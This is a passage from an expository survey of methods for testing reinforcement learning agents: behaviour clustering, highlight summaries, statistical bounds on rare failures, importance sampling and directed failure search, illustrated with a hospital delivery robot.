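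To find out which states are best for comparing agents, Stork and colleagues measured the correlation between differences in behaviour and differences in reward. In the maze, it was 0.29 across all positions and 0.72 across only the positions that either agent had visited. They conclude that comparisons should leave out unvisited states, where actions are more or less random. Correlation with reward is a sensible criterion for a search algorithm looking for better agents, but a poor one for safety assurance or discovery, because a distance that followed reward perfectly would add nothing to the reward. Unvisited states may also matter later, for instance when building work closes a corridor and sends the robot somewhere new.

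### Coverage

Coverage metrics measure how many different situations an agent has been through. In the epidemic study by Gaur and colleagues, a situation consisted of the share of people with mild infections, the share of people in hospital, and the share of households in severe financial trouble. The researchers divided each share into five ranges, which gives 125 combinations, of which the simulation could reach 45. State coverage is the percentage of those 45 that an algorithm visited during training. A second metric counts combinations of situation and action.

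These metrics changed the ranking of the eight algorithms. When good masks were plentiful, the standard version of the algorithm TD3 came fourth on mean reward but first overall. It visited 29% of the possible situations, whereas the variant with the highest mean reward visited 11%. Standard TD3 would have stayed fourth if ranked only on the three metrics for rewards and outcomes, so its rise was due entirely to coverage. When good masks were scarce, coverage lifted a variant of another algorithm, DDPG, from third to first. The published rank totals do not quite match the published scores, but recalculating the totals gives the same two winners.

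It is doubtful that the new ranking is better. With plentiful masks, the algorithm with the highest coverage of all, 31%, did not bring the epidemic to its best state in any test run. Wide exploration can help an agent learn, but the coverage figures describe the training rather than the finished policy.

Coverage is more convincing as a check on the tests themselves. A tester could divide the hospital robot's speed, its distance from the nearest person and the number of people nearby into five ranges each, then mark which of the 125 combinations occurred during testing. The empty cells would show which conditions had not been tested. This soon becomes impractical as quantities are added, since ten of them would give $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, combinations. A filled cell also shows only that the robot has been in that situation, not that it handled it well.

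### Sorting trajectories into groups

All of these metrics require someone to choose the relevant features in advance. Clustering, which groups data by similarity without labels, partly relaxes this requirement. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, applied it to Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car rocks its way out of a valley. They changed the reward to −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, so that a higher total always meant a faster trip. Their analysis had five steps.

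1. **Encode.** They ran one trained policy from 100 starting points, spread evenly over the possible positions and speeds. At every timestep they recorded the output of the 64 units in the network's second-to-last layer. Moments that the policy treats alike should give similar numbers there.
2. **Reduce.** Many of the 64 numbers were constant or nearly duplicated others, and distances become less informative when there are many dimensions. A standard statistical check indicated that 13 dimensions would retain 99.9% of the variation. The researchers compressed the data to 13 with PaCMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together and distant points apart.
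3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called TRACLUS cut each trajectory wherever it changed course sharply, then grouped segments that lay close together and ran in similar directions. It leaves out segments with too few neighbours as noise. Remman and Lekkas assigned each of these to the nearest group anyway.
4. **Inspect.** They plotted the groups on a chart of position against speed, and used their knowledge of the task to work out what the car was doing in each.
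5. **Alter.** Where a group seemed to contain a mistake, they overrode the policy's action and ran the episode again.

The procedure found 42 groups, compared with 17 when the researchers skipped the reduction. Several of the 17 mixed different kinds of movement, such as accelerating left and accelerating right. The researchers judged by eye that the finer grouping was more useful.

Remman and Lekkas then examined starting points where the car has barely enough energy, or not quite enough, to climb straight to the goal. In one episode, the car first accelerated towards the goal, as if to climb directly, then rolled back for a longer run. They suspected that the policy had wrongly estimated the car's energy. When they forced the car to accelerate away from the goal for the first timestep, the total reward rose from 17 to 22, meaning the car arrived five steps sooner. In another episode, they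 forced the car to accelerate towards the goal for the first three steps, and the reward rose from 37 to 41.

The last step is the most valuable part of the method because it turns an interpretation into a prediction that can fail. However, each prediction was tested from only one starting point, so the results prove that the policy acted badly in those two episodes, but not that it has the same fault throughout the group. Showing that would have required overriding the action at many points inside the group and at similar points outside it. The researchers also concede that someone who knew this simple task could have found both mistakes without clustering.

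### Groups in a larger game

Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, analysed whole trajectories rather than the network's internals. Their agent commanded a small army in the strategy game StarCraft II and had to destroy an enemy command centre, but it could first capture other buildings to gain reinforcements. One of these, the Starport, supplied aircraft that the enemy could not shoot down.

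The researchers described each moment with 51 features, such as whether the army was advancing or whether anyone was defending the command centre. They converted each trajectory into a list of several thousand numbers measuring how often and how early each condition held and how closely one action tended to follow another. Their clustering algorithm started with each trajectory in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. They chose the number of groups using the Caliński–Harabasz score, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. Four groups scored best out of the options from two to ten.

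For the reinforcement learning agent, the four groups contained 535, 158, 205 and 2 trajectories. In the largest group, the agent tried to take one of the lesser buildings and then wandered about the middle of the map. In the group of 158, it usually captured the Starport and then attacked the command centre with aircraft. It often pulled its ground troops back to safety as soon as the Starport fell, and the researchers singled out this retreat as an interesting tactic. In the group of 205, it lost its whole army attacking one of the lesser buildings. These descriptions are much more informative than the agent's success rate of 13%. The researchers drew no conclusions from the group of 2, which was too small to establish a pattern.

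Sequeira and colleagues also analysed an expert program whose rules they had written themselves, so they knew what the method should find. The method again produced four groups, which matched the rules well. In one group, the program captured the Starport and sent only aircraft against the command centre, as its rules specified. The check was not fully independent, because the researchers had the expert's rules in mind when they set up the features, and someone analysing an unfamiliar agent would not have that help.

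The groups also partly reflect the scenario. One of the expert's groups consisted mainly of games with obstacles blocking the way and no Starport, so its trajectories may have looked alike because the maps were similar. A similar analysis of the hospital robot might only separate trajectories in corridors from those in lobbies. A tester can avoid this by clustering trajectories from the same configuration, or check for it by seeing whether the groups remain after matching trajectories by configuration.

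### An attempt at replication

It is easy to read a meaning into a group, so it matters whether other people find the same one. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce a method that Deshmukh and colleagues published in 2023. The method clusters the trajectories an agent was trained on, removes one cluster at a time, retrains the agent and checks which of its decisions change. One of the original claims was that each cluster represented a recognisable behaviour.

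In a simple grid world, Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed the claim. They found the same three patterns, including trajectories that ended in lava, and counted a pattern only if more than 90% of a cluster's trajectories shared it. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they could match only one of the three reported behaviours, refilling the oxygen tanks, to a cluster. They found no interpretable clusters for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They also tested two more Atari games, Breakout and Q\*Bert, but the results were inconclusive in both.

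The original clusters may still be meaningful despite these failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the original code only for the grid world, so they had to write the rest themselves, and they used a different version of Seaquest and less training. But a safety case could hardly rely on groups that lose their meaning when a competent team rebuilds the analysis from the published description.

The researchers also repeated a test of human understanding with 20 people. Each participant saw four trajectories, including two from the cluster to which the method attributed a decision, and chose the one that best explained the decision. Participants chose one of those two about 72.5% of the time. This is modest evidence, since random guessing would succeed half the time, and the researchers considered the sample too small to support the original claim.

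### Rare behaviours, causes and the number of groups

A behaviour that occurs in one delivery in 10,000 will probably be missing from a sample of 900 trajectories, since the chance that none of them contains it is $0.9999^{900}$, or about 91%. If an example does appear, a clustering algorithm will usually treat it as noise or absorb it into a larger group, as Remman and Lekkas did deliberately with their leftover segments. For safety purposes, those leftovers deserve attention first. The two odd StarCraft trajectories might have been a malfunction or the start of a new strategy, and the only way to find out is to watch them.

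Clusters also do not reveal causes. Suppose one cluster contains all the deliveries in which the hospital robot passed people at speed, and most of them took place in the evening. The lighting might have affected the camera, the corridors might have been emptier, or the robot might have been carrying lighter loads. To find out which explanation is right, a tester has to change one factor at a time and run the policy again. Deshmukh and colleagues did a similar experiment when they removed training data and retrained, but theirs was designed to find which past experience shaped a decision.

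There is also no single correct number of groups. Remman and Lekkas got 17 or 42 from the same trajectories, depending on one preparatory step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got fewer groups when they switched to another clustering algorithm, which merged groups that had overlapped. The expert StarCraft program had six rules, but clustering its behaviour gave four groups. The score that Sequeira and colleagues used cannot be calculated for a single group, so choosing the number of groups by this score always gives at least two, even when the behaviour varies smoothly and has no natural divisions. Any count of distinct failure types that testers get by clustering failures is uncertain for the same reason.

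### Choosing what people should watch

Somebody still has to look at the trajectories, and nobody can watch thousands of hours of uneventful driving. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed an algorithm that picks out short clips of the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It uses the Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst actions,

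$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Suppose the hospital robot has a person directly in front of it and estimates a return of 0.55 for braking, 0.10 for keeping its speed and −0.70 for accelerating. The state's importance is the highest estimate minus the lowest, which is 1.25. In an empty corridor, the three estimates might be 0.50, 0.53 and 0.55, giving an importance of only 0.05. The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, keeps the most important states the agent reaches, and adds the moments just before and after each one. Because the top clips may all show similar scenes, a second version compares each new state with the most similar one already chosen and keeps the more important of the two.

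Amir and Amir tested the summaries on people, using three agents trained on a version of Pacman for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants saw clips of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and earned a bonus for choosing the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Clips from the start of play were misleading when the weakest agent was compared with the strongest, possibly because the strongest took more risks early on. The advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over random clips was statistically clear for only one of the three pairs of agents. In a second experiment, with 48 people, this advantage was clear overall, and the version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids repetition helped further with the hardest pair.

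People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more certain. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers do not know what a short summary has left out. An inspector who feels reassured by a video of the hospital robot may also not know what the video left out.

The task was also easier than an inspector's. Anyone can find the better Pacman player by reading the scores, whereas an inspector needs to notice a dangerous habit in a robot that scores well. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that earlier user studies had concentrated on how proficient an agent seemed and whether people should trust it. It proposes selecting clips by criteria besides the gap in value. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) describes a study with a task closer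 to an inspector's, in which participants had to reflect on an agent's strategy as well as compare Pacman agents. The study compared HIGHLIGHTS clips with random ones, with and without an overlay marking what the agent was attending to.

HIGHLIGHTS also relies on the agent's own estimates, which is a more serious weakness for safety work. If the robot fails to recognise a patient who has fallen to the floor, its Q-values will be the same as for an empty corridor, the importance will be close to zero, and the clip will not appear in the summary. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise important states, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. For the hospital robot, distance to the nearest person, measured by the simulator, would be a safer criterion because it does not depend on what the robot has learned.

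Alternatively, users can ask for the clips they want. With *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), they fill in menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. On a simulated highway, for instance, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle, ends in lane 4 and stays behind a vehicle throughout. The system translates the request into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and searches a library of recorded trajectories for matches.

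Forty people without training in logic tried ASQ-IT, and the researchers analysed the answers of 38. Roughly 90% answered correctly on four of the six multiple-choice questions about what a request meant. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from overlooking the condition on the middle of the clip. In a second study, people with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent, and did better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. Amitai and colleagues also saw these participants form theories about the agent, test them with further requests and discard some.

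An investigator would want to work this way with the hospital robot's recordings, but would still have to come up with the questions. Rachum and colleagues point out that the menus offer only true-or-false conditions, so a user cannot ask about gradual properties such as how abruptly the car brakes. If a search for "person ahead, robot accelerates, collision" returns nothing, the recorded trajectories contain no such event. How reassuring that is depends on how many deliveries the library holds and how the testers chose them.

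## Random testing and the estimation of rare failures

When a tester draws configurations at random and sees no failure, a short calculation shows how much of that record luck could explain.

### What a clean series proves

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each episode, and the episodes are independent. The probability of no failure in $n$ episodes is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

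$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

For the hospital's limit of one collision in 10,000 deliveries, the tester needs 29,956 deliveries without a collision, or about 30,000. One robot making 200 deliveries a day would take 150 days.

This test also rejects many good robots. A robot that collides once in 20,000 deliveries, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing the series without a collision. A plan that allows one collision rejects fewer good robots but needs about 47,000 deliveries. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because someone who discards each failed series and starts again, up to ten times, would pass a robot exactly at the limit about 40% of the time.

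Research tests can be much smaller. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran each of three agents on 1,000 random configurations. The failure rates were 1.1% on Mountain Car, 1.6% for a two-legged walker and 7.2% for a car in simulated city traffic. A thousand episodes are enough to estimate rates of this size, since the 11 failures on Mountain Car put the true rate between about 0.5% and 2%. However, an agent with no failures in 1,000 episodes could still fail as often as once in every 330 episodes.

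### When the assumptions fail

Real deliveries are rarely independent, because those on the same day share staff, lighting and perhaps an obstacle such as a bed parked in a corridor. In the extreme case where all deliveries on a given day have the same outcome, 150 days provide only 150 independent observations, and the bound rises from 0.01% to 2%. A simulator can largely avoid this problem by drawing a new configuration for each delivery.

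The test configurations must also occur as often as they do in real use. For example, the robot may collide once in 100,000 corridor deliveries and once in 1,000 lobby deliveries. If 1% of test deliveries cross the lobby, the robot has a 55% chance of completing 30,000 test deliveries without a collision. In a hospital where 20% of deliveries cross the lobby, it would collide at about twice the permitted rate.

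A tester can allow for this error if its size has a known limit. If no condition is more than $K$ times as common in use as in testing, the true failure probability is at most $K$ times the failure probability in testing, and the bound becomes $3K/n$. With $K = 20$, the 30,000 clean deliveries support only the claim that at most one delivery in 500 ends in a collision. If a condition occurs in use but never in testing, $K$ is infinite and this method gives no bound, however many clean episodes are run.

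Finally, the calculation applies to one fixed policy. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, and that engineers can trust the repaired program only after it has run for a long time without failing. A supplier who retrains the robot after a collision therefore has to start counting failure-free runs from zero again.

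### The limits of reliability testing

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about requirements such as fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour for aircraft systems. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. They used a Bayesian argument, which combines test results with what the engineers believed beforehand. If the engineers start with no idea of the failure rate $\lambda$, then after $t_0$ hours without failure its probability density is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of surviving another $t$ hours over this density gives

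$$R(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t} .$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is thus an even chance of another 1,000 without one. The same density gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below $3/t_0$, so the Bayesian and ordinary calculations agree here.

Strong prior beliefs would allow stronger claims, but the engineers would have to justify them. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, they must have more or less believed it already. A good record with earlier products adds little support. If a developer's previous $n$ systems all met the target and nothing else is known, the expected probability that the next one will is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or about 92% after ten successes.

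Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that nobody has to rely on such software. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that never assumed a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software. The hospital's limit is the same, and a tester with enough time can check it. Checking a limit of one in ten million with a single robot would take about 400 years.

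In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did similar calculations for self-driving cars, using 2013 rates for American drivers. The table gives the miles of driving needed at 95% confidence.

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
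| Estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive the same total distance. The figure in the second row is so much higher than the one in the first because estimating a failure rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 failures, whatever the rate is.

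In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objects that this reasoning ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop an autonomous car without precautions that justify some confidence in its safety before it is driven, so the researcher and colleagues asked how much the driving adds to that confidence. This question is more realistic, but they still found strong claims hard to prove.

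### Importance sampling

Random testing mostly tests easy configurations. Importance sampling tests risky ones more often than they occur in use, then corrects the estimated failure rate for this oversampling.

1. Write down the ordinary distribution $P(x)$, the probability of each configuration $x$ in real use.
2. Choose a sampling distribution $q(x)$ that favours risky configurations.
3. Draw $n$ configurations from $q$, run one episode in each, and record $c_i = 1$ for a failure and $c_i = 0$ otherwise.
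4. Give each episode the weight $w(x_i) = P(x_i)/q(x_i)$, which is small for configurations that the tester has over-represented.
5. Average the weighted failures:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, c_i .$$

The estimate is right on average. If $f(x)$ is the chance of failure in configuration $x$, the expected value of each term is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x P(x) f(x) = p .$$

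The cancellation works only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

Suppose 1% of configurations are hard, and the robot fails in 1% of those and never elsewhere. The true failure probability is $0.01 \times 0.01$, or one in 10,000. A random tester would need about a million episodes to see 100 failures. A tester who runs only hard configurations sees about 100 failures in 10,000 episodes. Each failure has a weight of $0.01/1 = 0.01$, so the estimate is $0.01 \times 100/10{,}000$, which is also one in 10,000. This estimate is about as precise as the random tester's and takes a hundredth of the episodes.

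If the robot also fails once in 5,000 easy configurations, perhaps because sunlight sometimes blinds a sensor, the true failure probability is about three in 10,000. A tester who runs only hard configurations still estimates one in 10,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000, and cannot detect the mistake from the data.

The usual remedy is to draw some episodes from the ordinary distribution. If half the episodes come from there and half from the hard configurations, easy configurations have a weight of 2 and hard ones about 0.02. In 10,000 episodes the tester runs about 4,950 easy configurations and expects one failure among them, which would raise the estimate to about three in 10,000. But there is a 37% chance that the tester sees no such failure and the estimate stays at one in 10,000. Even 4,950 easy episodes without a failure show only that the robot fails in fewer than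 about six in 10,000 easy configurations, which is too weak to support the hospital's claim. For a safety certificate, importance sampling therefore saves effort only if the engineers have other reasons to believe that the easy configurations are safe.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper confidence bound for such mixtures. If a share $\alpha$ of episodes comes from the risky region and the rest from the ordinary distribution, no weight can exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the failure probability is then at most

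$$\hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)} ,$$

where $V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. They tested the bound on a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller, using a million runs and a confidence of 99.9999%. It gave 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling and a true value of about 1.37%.

The advantage disappears when failures are very rare. With no failures, only the last term remains. At 95% confidence and with an even mixture, that term falls to one in 10,000 after about 172,000 episodes, almost six times as many as plain random testing needs.

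### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

To choose $q$ well, a tester has to know where the agent is likely to fail, but a good agent provides few examples of failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got their examples from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the configuration, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. The data came from the later part of the agent's own training, so they didn't have to collect any separately.

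They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, a humanoid started in a random pose and failed if it fell. To find a failure, the tester drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

To estimate the failure probability, the researchers used importance sampling with

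$$q(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)} ,$$

where $f$ is now the predicted chance of failure. The square root gives the most precise estimate when the prediction is correct and the outcome in a given configuration is partly random. A configuration with a 4% chance of failure then gets twice as much extra testing as one with a 1% chance. In practice, the tester draws a configuration from the ordinary distribution, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise draws again.

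| Episodes needed | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

In the median case, random search needed 198 times as many episodes as guided search to find a failure in driving, and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid. The median humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes after just under 300,000 episodes of training. By the $3/n$ rule, a random tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more than the agent needed to learn the task. Random search took 77 hours on average to find a failure in this agent, while guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

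A simpler method, repeating the configurations in which the agent had failed during training, needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid agent. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to cope with those poses but still fell from others.

Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training. Of these, 36 never failed under random testing, so a random tester could not rank them. Using the guided estimates, the researchers identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one a random tester would choose. Reliability did not rise steadily with training, so picking the final version would have been a poor strategy.

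### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

The savings were much smaller for estimation than for search, about 14-fold in driving and 34-fold for the humanoid, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the total, while a search can stop at the first failure it finds. The guided tester's success rate also does not measure risk. The humanoid fell about once in 33 episodes under guided search and once in 110,000 under ordinary conditions, and only the second figure belongs in a safety claim. A search that finds no failure does not give an upper bound on the failure rate, because it may have looked in the wrong places.

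*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adds that search methods tend to settle on a single failure, often the most likely or most severe. One failure is enough for an engineer who wants something to repair. One example can also be enough to discover a strategy, but a failure predictor leads the tester only towards outcomes already labelled as failures, and so would not lead to a strange but successful gait. Random testing does not have this bias, but a tester needs 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a strategy that the agent uses once in 10,000.

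### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

The predictor is useful only if the agent's earlier failures resemble its later ones. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with the formula

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta) ,$$

where $g$ is the difficulty of the configuration and $h$ the overall weakness of the agent version $\theta$. If this holds, every version finds the same configurations hard, and training only scales all the risks down. The predictor can learn $g$ from the weak versions. It does not matter if it gets $h$ wrong, since a constant factor changes neither the ranking of configurations nor the sampling distribution.

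An agent can also acquire new ways of failing as it trains. Rachum and colleagues' simulated car first learned to slow down, and later learned to drive fast even though it crashed more often. A predictor trained on the slow versions would have had few examples of high-speed crashes. Early versions of a hospital robot might likewise hit people because they brake late, while the finished robot brakes well but might hit people when it squeezes through gaps that the early versions never tried.

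Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor missed little, because badly under-sampled failures would have made the estimates unstable. This is good evidence for their two tasks, where they had measured the true probabilities with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. A tester without such a reference could get a stable estimate that is too low, as in the example of the blinded sensor. The researchers acknowledge this risk and note that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates danger. For the humanoid, they chose a network that assigns higher risk to unfamiliar poses. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

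### Recent work on learned controllers

Uesato's predictor scores only the starting configuration, but many failures develop from small disturbances during an episode, such as sensor errors or pushes. Delecki and colleagues choose a disturbance at every timestep according to the system's current state. For a pendulum that is already leaning left, for example, their algorithm learns to push it further left. The weight of an episode is then a product,

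$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)} ,$$

where $d$ is the ordinary probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$ and $q$ the probability under the test. Small ratios accumulate quickly. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.05 at each step gives a weight of about 130, and a ratio of 0.95 gives 0.006, so a few episodes can dominate the average. On four simulated systems, the method was more accurate than random testing and earlier forms of importance sampling. Unlike Uesato's method, it needs a score for how close each episode came to failure.

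Other researchers are trying to make the sampling distribution more dependable. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the failure regions first, then fit a distribution to them, with limits that keep the variance finite. They caution that finite variance does not guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed number of samples. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) chooses where to sample using a surrogate model, a learned predictor of test outcomes that needs little compute.

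*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to a simulated four-legged robot trained by reinforcement learning. A learned risk model selected the bumps and hollows in the robot's path. From about 120,000 of these guided runs, the paper estimated that under ordinary sampling the robot would fall, collide, get stuck or run out of time in 3.58 of every 10,000 runs. Ordinary sampling would therefore have produced about 43 failures in that many runs, whereas the guided runs produced at least 681.

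The same researchers also tested a real robot arm that had learned from demonstrations to put a banana on a plate. They estimated a failure rate of 11.15% from 50 weighted trials, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. This is narrower than the interval of roughly plus or minus nine percentage points that 50 ordinary trials would give. However, the weights were very uneven. The effective sample size,

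$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} ,$$

was only 12.44. The interval came from resampling the 50 trials, so it could not allow for a heavily weighted failure that happened not to occur. He and colleagues state that their results are not a safety certification for robots working among people.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended the approach to language models. Like Uesato and colleagues, they used a version of the agent that fails more often, but they created it by altering the model's parameters until the rare output became common. Both versions assign a known probability to every text, so the researchers could calculate the importance weights exactly. They tested two small models on more than 300 artificial events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities below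 $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events this rare fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

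## Automated search for failures

Random testing does not use the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. If the hospital delivery robot nearly hits someone who steps out from behind a parked bed, the next random test may well take place in an empty corridor. A directed search would repeat the scenario with the person stepping out a little sooner. Researchers have automated directed search in several ways, and some of the resulting programs find thousands of failures in 12 hours.

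### The search loop

Most directed testers repeat the same cycle:

1. Choose a configuration, such as the starting positions and walking speeds of the people in a corridor.
2. Run the frozen policy in a simulator until the episode ends.
3. Score the episode by how close it came to a failure.
4. Change the configuration slightly, building on the ones with the most promising scores.
5. Repeat until time runs out, saving every configuration in which the agent failed.

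The score needs to show how close each run came to failure. A pass-or-fail score is the same for every configuration until the first collision, so it can't guide the search. The smallest distance between the robot and a person is more useful. If that distance drops from 80 to 40 centimetres when someone walks faster, the tester can try an even faster walk.

Many testers use the agent's return as the score, assuming that a low return means the agent came close to failing, but a search for low returns could miss some unsafe behaviour. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, separates functional faults, in which an agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which it earns too little. A car that ignores a stop sign has a functional fault, but it may arrive sooner and earn more.

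### Fuzzing, genetic search and boundary states

Fuzzing is an established way to test ordinary software with large numbers of altered inputs. MDPFuzz, introduced by Pang and colleagues in 2022, applies it to policies. The program keeps a pool of starting configurations, picks one with a probability that depends on rewards, alters it and runs the agent. It adds the altered configuration to the pool if a statistical model finds the resulting sequence of states unlikely given the earlier ones. A later replication found that simpler versions without this model often detected more failures in less time. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) had to switch the model off for a simulated humanoid because it took about 553 seconds to analyse each test.

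Zolfagharian's tester, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates in a population. Each candidate is a whole episode, written as a list of states and actions. STARLA starts from recorded episodes and splices them into new ones. A learned predictor estimates how likely each new episode is to contain a failure, so the search needs few simulations. But a spliced episode may be one the agent would never produce, so STARLA must run the agent to confirm any failure.

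Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, look for dangerous situations without using the agent at all. Their search program plays the game itself. It tries one action after another, and when it reaches an unsafe state it steps back and tries something else. The points on its successful route from which it had to retreat are the boundary states, where a wrong action can make failure unavoidable. If actions have random effects, the program repeats each one. To see an outcome of probability $p$ at least once with confidence $c$, it needs

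$$\frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

repetitions, which is 22 for $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$.

The tester then replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state, hands control to the agent for 40 steps and records whether it survives. Further tests start slightly before or after the boundary, or force the agent through every short combination of actions near it. Tappler and colleagues tried this on agents trained to play Super Mario Bros. In the basic tests, an agent with many possible actions failed about 38% of the time, and one with only two actions failed about 10% of the time.

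The search program chose the route to each boundary state, and a cautious agent might never reach those states on its own, so neither figure is a failure rate for normal play. Similar tests on the hospital robot would measure how well it recovers from a bad position, which is useful to know if staff sometimes push it into one.

### Quality-diversity search

A search that optimises a single score can return many versions of the same failure. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the best solution for each distinct kind of behaviour. The user first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of features of the trajectory. For the hospital robot, these might be average speed and average distance from the wall.

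MAP-Elites, one of the most widely used algorithms of this type, works as follows:

1. Divide the range of possible descriptors into a grid of cells.
2. Run the agent in some random configurations and store each configuration in the cell that matches the agent's behaviour.
3. Pick a stored configuration, alter it and run the agent again.
4. Find the cell for the new trajectory. If the cell is empty, store the new configuration there. If not, keep whichever configuration has the better score.
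5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Roboticists usually apply MAP-Elites to policies, for example to collect many different ways of walking. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) kept the policy fixed and varied the configuration. They also reversed the score, so each cell kept the configuration in which the agent earned the lowest return.

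Novelty search ignores the return. It runs a group of configurations, measures how far each resulting descriptor is from those already seen, and alters the most unusual ones to make the next group. In the version that Mazouni and colleagues used, the novelty of configuration $x$ is

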